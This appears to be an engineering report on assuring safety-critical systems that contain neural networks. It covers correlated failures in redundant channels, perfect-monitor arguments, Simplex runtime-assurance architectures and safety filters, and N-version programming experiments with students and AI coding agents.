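In theory, splitting an integrity requirement between redundant networks can greatly reduce testing. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use an example based on German road deaths. In their most favourable case, a car's perception is allowed to cause one fatal accident in five billion kilometres, and testing this directly would take about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident. If two networks fail independently and either can detect the danger alone, each is allowed to fail about once in 70,000 kilometres. Testing each network then takes only about 260,000 kilometres.

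This calculation depends on independence. Let X equal 1 when the first channel fails on a demand and 0 otherwise, and let Y do the same for the second. The chance that both fail is the average of X times Y, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. If each channel fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, this becomes:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

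With p = 0.001 and no correlation, both channels fail on one demand in a million. With ρ = 0.07, the second term is 0.00007, and the total rises to about 71 in a million. When p is small, the total is close to ρp, so the second channel divides the failure probability by about 1/ρ, here 14, almost regardless of how good the two channels are. For the most diverse networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained, the correlation was close to 0.60, so a second channel would reduce the failure probability by less than half.

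This problem is easy to miss with some measures of redundancy, because they measure the failures prevented, while an integrity level depends on the failures that remain. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the reliability gain from voting between programs, divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A similar calculation for the pair above gives 93%, because the second channel prevents 93% of the first channel's failures.

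Two channels' failures can be correlated even if their developers never met. Suppose 1.4% of demands involve thick fog, each network fails on 7.1% of those, and neither fails on anything else. Suppose also that their failures are independent within the fog. Each network still fails on about one demand in 1,000 overall, and both fail on 0.014 × 0.071², or about 7.1 in 100,000. The correlation of 0.07 arises entirely because some demands are harder than others. A failure of the first network is a sign of fog, which makes a failure of the second more likely.

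The correlation can in principle be negative if one channel is best where the other is worst, as a designer might hope of a camera and a radar. But in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) say they know of no way to claim a negative correlation with high confidence for a particular system.

Measuring the correlation does not avoid the limit on testing. To show that the second network misses no more than one in 1,000 of the first network's failures, testers would need to see about 3,000 of those failures with none shared. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that takes three million demands, the same number they would need to test the pair directly for a PFD of one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue more generally that the probability of a shared failure enters the system's failure probability directly, so testers have to measure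 it to the same precision as the system target. In their example, program versions each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

Hardware engineers usually account for shared failures with a *beta-factor*, β, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures whose cause also disables the other channel. The pair's failure probability is then roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². With β = 0.07 and p = 0.001, this again gives 7.1 in 100,000, since β and ρ are nearly interchangeable when failures are rare. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a scoring table that turns features such as physical separation and diversity into a β between about 0.5% and 10%. The table is meant for hardware and does not cover shared training data or labelling rules.

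### A simple channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a kind of channel pair for which multiplying probabilities is valid. The work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and a required PFD of 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

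Call the complex channel A and the simple channel B. In their terminology, B is "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so B has some probability of being imperfect. If A works on a given demand, the reactor shuts down whatever B does. If A fails and B is perfect, B shuts it down. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

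P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The first step conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The second step assumes that A's failure is independent of B's imperfection. This is much easier to defend than independence between the failures of two fallible channels, because A fails on a particular demand, whereas B's imperfection is fixed once B is built. Fog may cause A to fail and may also expose an existing fault in B, but it cannot create one.

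*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) uses two urns to explain a close variant of the argument. One urn holds a ball for each demand that A might meet, coloured black if A would fail on it. The other holds a ball for each program that B's developers might have written, coloured black if the program is not good enough. Drawing from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

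On the warehouse robot, A could be a network that detects people and stops the robot, and B a laser scanner with a simple stopping rule. About 3,000 representative demands without a failure would support a PFD of 0.001 for the network. If assessors put the chance that B is imperfect at 0.01, the pair's PFD is at most 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating that PFD by testing the pair directly would take 300,000 demands. This calculation gives the network credit for its measured performance, whereas the N+1 rule gives no credit to a network without a systematic capability rating.

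The network cannot take B's place in this argument, because B must be possibly perfect. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider a possibly perfect learned model unlikely for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. They also show that a classifier's average error over the inputs it meets in service is the same quantity as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which the argument requires for A.

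Evidence about B has to support perfection, not just a low failure rate. It can include a formal proof that the code meets its specification, scrutiny of that specification, and tests without a failure, since one failure in the final tests refutes the claim. Littlewood and Rushby regard probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 as credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them. Tests alone may not raise confidence much, because a program that fails once in a billion demands would probably pass them too.

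Zhao and colleagues therefore relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a PFD so small that the channel will probably never fail in service. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, they suggest a PFD of about 0.0001, which gives a 99% chance of no failure. Tests can provide evidence for a PFD that small, but the bound on the system's PFD then gains an extra term of about 0.0001. In the robot example, this term would be ten times the original product.

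For a monitor that checks a continuously running component, Littlewood and Rushby replace A's PFD with the rate at which the component violates a safety requirement. They also add a term for failures of anything the component and monitor share, such as a sensor. If a learned driving component issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the limit is 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, the monitor's probability of imperfection must be at most 0.0001. That is the most optimistic value in their range, and it leaves none of the accident limit for failures of shared sensors.

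The resulting rate is an average over monitors that might have been built, but every car in a fleet has the same monitor design. A perfect design stops every dangerous command within its specification, while a serious flaw in the design would be present in every car.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

The product rule assumes that assessors know both probabilities. In practice they have to estimate them, and their doubts about one are often connected to their doubts about the other.

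Suppose they are 90% sure that the developers understood the safety requirements. Their estimates of A's PFD and B's probability of imperfection are 0.0001 and 0.001 if the developers understood, and 0.01 and 0.1 if the developers misunderstood. The weighted averages are then 0.00109 for A and 0.0109 for B, and their product is 1.2 in 100,000. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging, which gives 10 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the case in which the developers misunderstood.

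Littlewood and Rushby handle this by introducing a probability C that something common to both channels, such as a misread requirement, makes both fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect), where the last two probabilities are now conditional on there being no such common fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, based on the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. With 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B, the result is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Improving both channels to 0.0001 would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would remain just above 10⁻⁵.

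Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid estimating how the doubts are connected, but their bounds can be very weak. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of two claims, that A's PFD is below 10⁻⁵ and that B's probability of imperfection is below 0.01. The assessor's average PFD for the system could still be as high as 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide, with A always failing and B certainly imperfect. If the assessor can rule out values above 0.001 for A and 0.1 for B, the bound falls to 10⁻⁵. Excluding the very bad cases therefore helps far more than slightly strengthening the main claims.

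### Needless triggering

A second channel can also act when nothing is wrong. In a pair where either channel can shut down the reactor, A cannot stop B from doing so needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby bound the added rate of needless shutdowns by the probability that B is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by the rate at which an imperfect B would trigger them. A low demand rate does not reduce this risk, because B can trigger a needless shutdown without a demand.

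They suggest that testing could support a rate of about 0.001 needless triggers per hour for an imperfect monitor. If the probability that the monitor is imperfect is also about 0.001, it would trigger needlessly about once in a million hours. That rate would be acceptable for a warehouse robot that merely stops, but it is 100 times the hardware target for unnecessary hard braking on a motorway, which can be an ASIL D hazard.

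Even a perfect monitor can trigger needlessly if the condition it checks for does not reliably indicate danger. Littlewood and Rushby cite American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitoring function treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The roll rates were real, and the reset blanked the main displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so better assurance of its code would not have helped.

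How well a rule matches the danger varies between situations, so the two authors treat the match as reliable to some degree rather than perfect. This matters for learned components. A braking monitor may apply its rule flawlessly to the distances it receives, but the fog that hides a pedestrian from the network's camera can also shorten the range of the monitor's laser scanner. The product rule then covers the monitor's software but not the sensors, which are two fallible channels with correlated failures.

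### Charging a network's errors to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe propose counting a learned component's errors as random failures. Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement, which is normally distributed within each group. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1, which they split equally between the hardware and the classifier. A left object causes a dangerous error if its measurement is above a chosen threshold.

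The developers have to estimate each group's mean and spread from samples, so they use pessimistic limits for both and also count the chance that each limit is wrong against the budget. The classifier's 0.05 consists of 0.025 for errors and 0.0125 for each of the two limits. This puts the threshold about two standard deviations above the pessimistic mean for left objects.

The same division of the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 would leave 0.000025 for errors and move the threshold to about 4.1 standard deviations. A sample of 1,000 left objects would almost certainly include none that far out. The claimed error rate would then depend on the assumption that the distribution stays normal at its extremes, where the developers have no data. A camera image has millions of measurements instead of one, and nobody knows their distribution.

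A record of successful use is not an easy substitute because, as Braband and Schäbe observe, the failure-free hours they require for each SIL are hard to accumulate.

A failure probability is meaningful for a fixed network even though the network's errors are systematic. Butler and Finelli note that ordinary software also has fixed faults, and that its failures appear random because its inputs do. Adding the network's failure probability to the hardware's gives a valid upper bound on the probability that at least one of them fails, however closely their failures are related.

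The objection matters more when someone treats the network like a relay in other calculations, because two copies of a network fail on the same image, while two relays of the same make usually wear out at different times.

### Which splits the mathematics supports

Braband and Schäbe also offer a simpler alternative, in which a conventional system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks harmful ones. This split does not require the two parts to fail independently, because they can't fail together more often than the monitor fails. The same reasoning supports Morikawa and Matsubara's proposal and the D(D) + QM(D) split for road vehicles. However, the monitor's PFD must apply to the errors the network makes in real use. A monitor that catches 99.9% of errors staged in clear weather may catch far fewer if the real ones happen mostly in fog.

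The result for possibly perfect channels also supports giving the network some credit. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it could provide a formal basis for the aviation rule that pairs a main channel at DAL C with a monitor at DAL A. DAL C corresponds to major failures, which have a probability limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If a network met that limit and its monitor had a 10⁻⁴ chance of being imperfect, the product would be 10⁻⁹, the limit for catastrophic failures. This requires the most optimistic figure for the monitor and almost no contribution from shared causes, and assessors have to judge both.

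No such calculation supports splitting ASIL D into B(D) + B(D), or using two members at DAL B for a catastrophic failure condition. These levels do not represent probabilities of design error, so they cannot be multiplied. The rules rest on a judgement about how much independent development is worth. The N+1 rule also rests on judgement, but it is more cautious. Its credit of one SIL corresponds to a β of 10%, so the second element has to catch nine in ten of the first one's failures.

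Testers could check that much for two networks, although no standard offers the credit. If the first network failed on 30 demands and the second handled all 30 correctly, they could be 95% confident that the second fails on fewer than one in ten of the demands the first fails on. Collecting 30 failures from a network that fails once in 1,000 demands would take about 30,000 demands. The testers would still have to judge whether those demands represent the conditions of use.

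## What control theory proves about monitors and fallbacks

Engineers can justify giving a monitor the full integrity level and the learned component none only if the monitor stops every dangerous command. For some systems, they can prove that it does, even if the learned component issues the worst possible command at every moment. The proof doesn't require a failure rate for the learned component, but it depends on accurate knowledge of the system's state, physics and hazards.

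### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that they could replace control software without stopping the equipment. New software may contain errors, so a trusted controller must be ready to take over. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the architecture on a vapour deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) turned the idea of keeping a trusted controller ready into a general principle for using complex software safely.

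The *advanced controller* is the high-performing but unverified component, such as a neural network. The *baseline controller* is the simple, verified fallback. The *decision module* combines the monitor and the switch. The *plant* is the physical system under control, such as a car.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Programmers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast, complex one. A small verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

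It is easy to check whether a list is sorted, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore proposes accepting any command from which the system could still recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. Under its more complex normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

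### The recoverable region and the proof

The decision module must act while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the states from which a given baseline controller can recover. Let s be the system's state, such as its position and speed. Let f(s, a) be its state one time step after command a, β(s) the baseline controller's command in state s, and U the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable region* R is the largest set of states with two properties:

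- R contains no state in U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

At each step, the decision module computes f(s, a), where a is the advanced controller's command. If the result is in R, the module sends a to the plant. Otherwise it sends β(s).

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in R. If the decision module accepts the advanced controller's command, the next state is in R, because the module has checked that. If it rejects the command, the next state is in R by the second property. So a system that starts in R stays there, and it never reaches an unsafe state because R contains none.

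This argument holds regardless of how the advanced controller chose its command, whether the controller is a network, a person or a random number generator. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, but they would have to repeat it after changing the brakes.

This is the best theoretical support so far for the D(D) + QM(D) split. However, Hobbs and colleagues do not want runtime assurance to replace all confidence in the main controller, and the aviation rules behind ASTM F3269 also require some confidence in it. That confidence is still needed because a bad controller may repeatedly push the system to the edge of R, where small errors in the proof's assumptions matter most.

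### What the proof assumes

Some of the assumptions are explicit in the definitions, while others concern the computers and machinery that carry out the commands:

- The system starts in R. A monitor that switches on when a fast car is already ten metres from a lorry guarantees nothing.
- The decision module receives the true state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the full state, and note that reconstructing it from incomplete observations is error-prone.
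- The model f is accurate. If wind or worn brakes could change the next state, the check must hold for the worst case.
- U includes every state that people would consider unsafe.
- The baseline controller works, and the actuators carry out its commands.
- Faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the baseline controller or the decision module. Sha calls this condition "protection".
- The decision module and baseline controller always finish their calculations in time.
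- The system does not pass through an unsafe state between two checks.

A mechanical fault can break several of these assumptions at once. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) points out that a physical failure may change how the plant responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer suits it. A burst tyre, for example, changes a car's steering and braking distance.

### When a car must start braking

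Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The baseline controller applies the brakes fully, which slows the car by 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. If the car holds its speed during the delay, it needs this distance to stop:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The recoverable region at this speed is therefore every gap of at least 43.3 metres. The decision module must act earlier, because the car keeps moving between checks. With ten checks a second, it must reject a command to hold the current speed once the gap is below 45.3 metres. A command to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared would also leave the car going faster at the next check, so its limit is 46.5 metres.

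These limits protect the car only if the measured gap is right. If the sensor overstates the gap by 3 metres, the baseline controller may not take over until the true gap is 40.3 metres. In that case, the car would hit the lorry at √(2 × 6 × 3) = 6 metres per second. An error of 12 metres would raise the impact speed to 12 metres per second.

A safety margin solves this problem if engineers can bound the error. Switching 3 metres earlier covers any error up to 3 metres. But no practical margin covers a lorry that the sensor fails to detect. If the sensor first reports it at 30 metres, the car hits it at nearly 13 metres per second, even though the decision module and baseline controller work as designed.

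Errors in the model are just as serious. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the baseline controller took over at 43.3 metres, the car would hit the lorry at about 11.5 metres per second.

So the proof means that the safety argument no longer depends on the learned planner, but it still depends on perception. As with the collision monitor on the motorway, the sensing needs the same integrity level as the decision module. If the sensing relies on a neural network, only experiments can show how well a monitor of that network works.

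### Finding a large enough region

For a car braking in a straight line, a short formula gives R. For most systems, R is hard to compute, so engineers use a smaller set that they can prove the baseline controller never leaves. This is safe but makes the decision module switch earlier than necessary. If the set is very small, the baseline controller will be in charge most of the time and the learned component will add little.

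One way to find such a set is with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that always decreases while the baseline controller is running. The states where this function is below a given value form a set that the system cannot leave. These sets are often simple ellipsoids, which fit the true region poorly.

Alternatively, the decision module can simulate the baseline controller from the next state and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as a car at rest or an aircraft in a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method works better in changing surroundings, but that predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend. The method also takes more computation while the system is running.

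In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to get most of the benefit without the computing load. They calculate many regions in advance for different conditions and baseline controllers, and the decision module combines those that currently apply. They tested this with a learned main controller on a path-following robot, both in simulation and on real hardware. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. The worst case is the relevant figure for timeliness, but it is a measurement, not a proven upper limit.

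A switch based on a smaller region does not have to be very intrusive. In the simulated power grid of *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), such a switch took control from a neural network only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

### Filtering a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch discards the learned component's command, while a *safety filter* changes it only as much as needed for safety. At every step, the filters that Hobbs and colleagues describe solve a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the main controller's request that still meets a safety condition.

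The condition usually comes from a *barrier function* h, which is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, h cannot fall, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

If we ignore the car's brake delay, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, or g − v²/12. With α(h) equal to h per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration to at most 6h/v − 6. The table compares this filter with a switch when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second.

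| Gap | Filter | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Allows acceleration up to 2 m/s² | Allows any command |
| 50 m | Requires braking of at least 1 m/s² | Allows any command |
| 40 m | Requires braking of at least 4 m/s² | Allows any command |
| 33.3 m | Requires full braking at 6 m/s² | Requires full braking at 6 m/s² |

The filter intervenes more gently but starts about 20 metres earlier. A steeper α would make it act later and more abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulated vehicle whose main controller always demanded full acceleration towards a wall. Both methods prevented a collision, and the filter was slightly more conservative.

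Experts disagree about whether switches or filters are smoother in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can make the output jump back and forth, which wears out actuators, and that filters avoid this. Jäger and colleagues say that filters can have the same problem, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the safety condition on and off repeatedly. Both may be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may not be smooth with noisy sensors. A switch can also avoid rapid changes by keeping the baseline controller active until the system is well inside R.

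A more serious weakness of filters is that the optimisation problem may have no solution, or the computer may not find one in time. For the car in the table, full braking always meets the condition, but it is much harder to guarantee that a complicated system will always have an action that does. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when no solution is found in time.

The high integrity level then applies to the barrier function, the model, the state estimate, the optimiser and the backup. The optimiser is harder to assure than a switch because it computes the actuator command at every step.

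Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the baseline controller more weight near danger. Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands may cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle into the tree.

### Neural Simplex and handing control back

In the early Simplex designs, the baseline controller stayed in charge until someone re-enabled the advanced one. This is safe, but a robot that stops permanently after one bad command is not very useful. Phan and colleagues add a way to return control to the advanced controller and a way to correct the network that issued the bad command.

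While the baseline controller is in charge, the network keeps proposing commands, but they do not reach the plant. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and the training software penalises those that would have taken the system out of R. The decision module returns control to the network when a simulation shows that the network will not trigger another switch soon, or when the system is far enough from the edge of R. Returning control too early does not affect safety, because the decision module still checks every command.

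They tested this in simulation on a small rover that drives to a target through a field of obstacles. The decision module intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. They then ran the network without the baseline controller, before and after retraining, from the same 1,000 starting points. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of the original training improved the results less than this retraining did.

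The training method made a large difference. In a separate test with a pendulum, a network was trained on safe commands that replaced each of its unrecoverable ones. On its own, this network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands issued none. A learned component that has always had a monitor to correct it may therefore be very unsafe without one.

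The baseline controller, the decision module and the sensors they use still need the high integrity level. The network and its training software need no integrity level, provided they cannot interfere with those parts. This does not settle whether the system can be certified, because TR 5469 and EASA limit learning in service.

The rover's proof depends on its 32 distance sensors. Phan and colleagues assume that no obstacle sticks out more than one centimetre into the blind spot between neighbouring sensors. A thin pole in that gap would violate the assumption, and the rover could hit it without the decision module detecting any need to switch.

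Their other main example, an artificial pancreas, shows how a proof can leave out a hazard. The device gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, and the baseline controller turns the pump off. A deliberately undertrained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network did so in none. But U contains only states with dangerously low blood sugar. Turning off the pump protects against low blood sugar but makes high blood sugar worse, so a patient could be harmed while the system remained in R.

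The decision module must also switch in time, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered. After a large enough overdose, the controller has no safe action left. The module predicts this with a model of the patient, so it may switch too late for someone whose body responds differently from the model.

### Black-Box Simplex and checking the plan at runtime

Verifying a baseline controller can be very difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify it by checking the controller's plans while the system is running. The baseline controller can then be a neural network too.

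At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller adds a series of commands that should bring the system to safety, such as commands to pull over and stop. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan would keep the system safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

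The proof again goes step by step. The decision module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another that it has checked, so it always has a safe plan. Safety therefore depends on the first plan being safe, the checks being correct and the model of the system being accurate. The two controllers can produce any output without making the system unsafe, though it makes less progress if they perform badly.

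The main test simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. Mehmood and colleagues took neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart and applied them to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, which was set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone again failed, and the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

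With four aircraft, the networks were safe by themselves but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, with much smaller detours.

In this design, the high integrity level moves from the baseline controller to the decision module. The module contains a simulator and a store of plans, so it is much more complex than a braking-distance check. The sensors and the model also need the high level. The trade is attractive when checking a plan is easier than proving that a controller will always produce a good one.

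The F-16 tests used a simulation without random disturbances, so half a foot of clearance above the limit was enough, but wind would require a margin. In another test, with seven simulated robots, the decision module allowed for errors in measured position and speed. This took only about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, but the range of possible positions grew over time because a stored plan does not correct for errors as it runs.

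A stored plan also cannot respond to anything new. If a pedestrian steps into the path of a car that is pulling over, the plan is safe only in a model that does not include the pedestrian. The decision module can reject every new plan, but then it has only the old one to use.

### Synergistic Simplex and using the learned layer's output

Safety standards generally bar monitors from using unverified outputs from learned components. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor can sometimes use them to become less conservative without losing its guarantee.

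They build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in laser scans and a safety layer stops the car when the learned system misses one. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. This guarantee limits how fast the car can safely drive. For example, if the algorithm could guarantee detection only within 30 metres, the car in the braking example could drive at no more than about 16 metres per second.

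The conventional algorithm has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex gives it the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane. It can also report an obstacle to the learned planner, so that the planner can try to find another route before the safety layer brakes.

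Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer still protects the car when the learned obstacle detector fails, provided the lane detector is right. The lane detector must be independent of the obstacle detector, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or indirectly. They forbid the safety layer from using any learned output that also feeds into the obstacle detector, because one error could then disable both the safety layer and the detector.

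Each test was run ten times in a driving simulator, with the learned system made to behave as if it had not detected the obstacle. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system crashed every time, while both safety designs avoided every crash. With an obstacle close to the lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a separate simulation, giving the planner information about the obstacle let the car finish 29 of 39 runs.

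The improvement from one route to seven is encouraging, but ten runs are far too few to establish a failure rate. The safety claim depends on the proof, whose independence condition allows two detectors to share a camera, as they do here. Glare could hide a lorry from the obstacle detector and shift the detected lane boundary, so the safety layer places the lorry in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that when both detectors fail, the risk is higher with Synergistic Simplex than with Perception Simplex. They call the increase marginal, but their formula allows a large one. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, that it disables Synergistic Simplex's safety layer half the time, and that a missed obstacle always causes an accident when the safety layer isn't working. With both faults present, the chance of an accident is 10% under Perception Simplex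 and 55% under Synergistic Simplex.

The conventional obstacle detector, the braking function and the laser scanner still carry the high integrity level. The lane detector should carry it too, because the safety layer now relies on it. Bansal and colleagues compare relying on the lane detector to relying on the brakes, since safe driving requires both. But engineers can develop brakes, and not a learned lane detector, to ASIL D.

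The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. It extends to obstacles moving away from the car, but not to a child who runs into the road.

### States with no safe action

None of these designs can help once every available action leads to harm. A system that starts in R never reaches such a state if the model is right, but a new obstacle can put it in one even if the controller makes no mistake.

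A combination of hazards can also leave no safe action. In the braking example, suppose another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake just as hard. To avoid being hit from behind, the front car must brake at no more than about 4.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 53.3 metres to stop instead of 43.3. If the lorry first becomes visible at 48 metres and there is no room to steer around it, the front car can avoid the lorry or the car behind, but not both. A monitor that considers only the lorry would classify this state as recoverable.

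Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle several hazards in aircraft. An integrated system searches for one manoeuvre that avoids all of them, but is expensive to develop. A modular system has a separate monitor for each hazard and responds to the most urgent one first. It is easier to verify piece by piece, but it may steer the aircraft away from the ground and into forbidden airspace.

They note that when a collision is unavoidable, steering back towards the safe set is not necessarily the best response, and the controller may do better to minimise the damage. To do that, someone must decide in advance how much worse one collision is than another. The definition of R provides no basis for this comparison because it treats all the states in U as equally bad.

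## Experiments on redundancy and monitoring

The case for splitting an integrity requirement depends on how often redundant parts fail together and how many of a learned component's errors a monitor catches. Experiments can measure both. The best-known experiment on shared failures dates from the 1980s and used ordinary programs written by students.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

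In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. The computer runs all of them, and a voter picks the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and the students had strict instructions not to discuss the work with each other.

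Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the entry test would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed a case if any of its outputs was wrong.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together.

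Programs written at different sites still failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those cases. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would probably have had no failures in common. Using the Irvine program as a backup for the Virginia one would have prevented no failures in the million test cases.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program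 failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not to the specification.

### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected. They argued that the programs were developed through a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had run a study with a stricter process and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

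In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 test cases were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own work. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. Many of their own coincident failures came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own short one. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

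The reply is convincing on the main point, because the critics had no measurements of coincident failures to counter it. Their objection about scale was stronger, because programs of a few hundred lines written by students are weak evidence of how strongly failures would be correlated in a large industrial system. Knight and Leveson had also limited their conclusion to this one application. The experiment included no sensors or missile hardware, and it could not detect a mistake that the reference program shared with all the others.

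Voting made failures roughly 18 times less frequent. According to the reply, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for single programs and about 0.00004 for groups of three. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001. The measured improvement was still larger than the factor of ten that the N+1 rule grants for two elements, so the rule looks fairly sensible.

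### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with a predicted 115.

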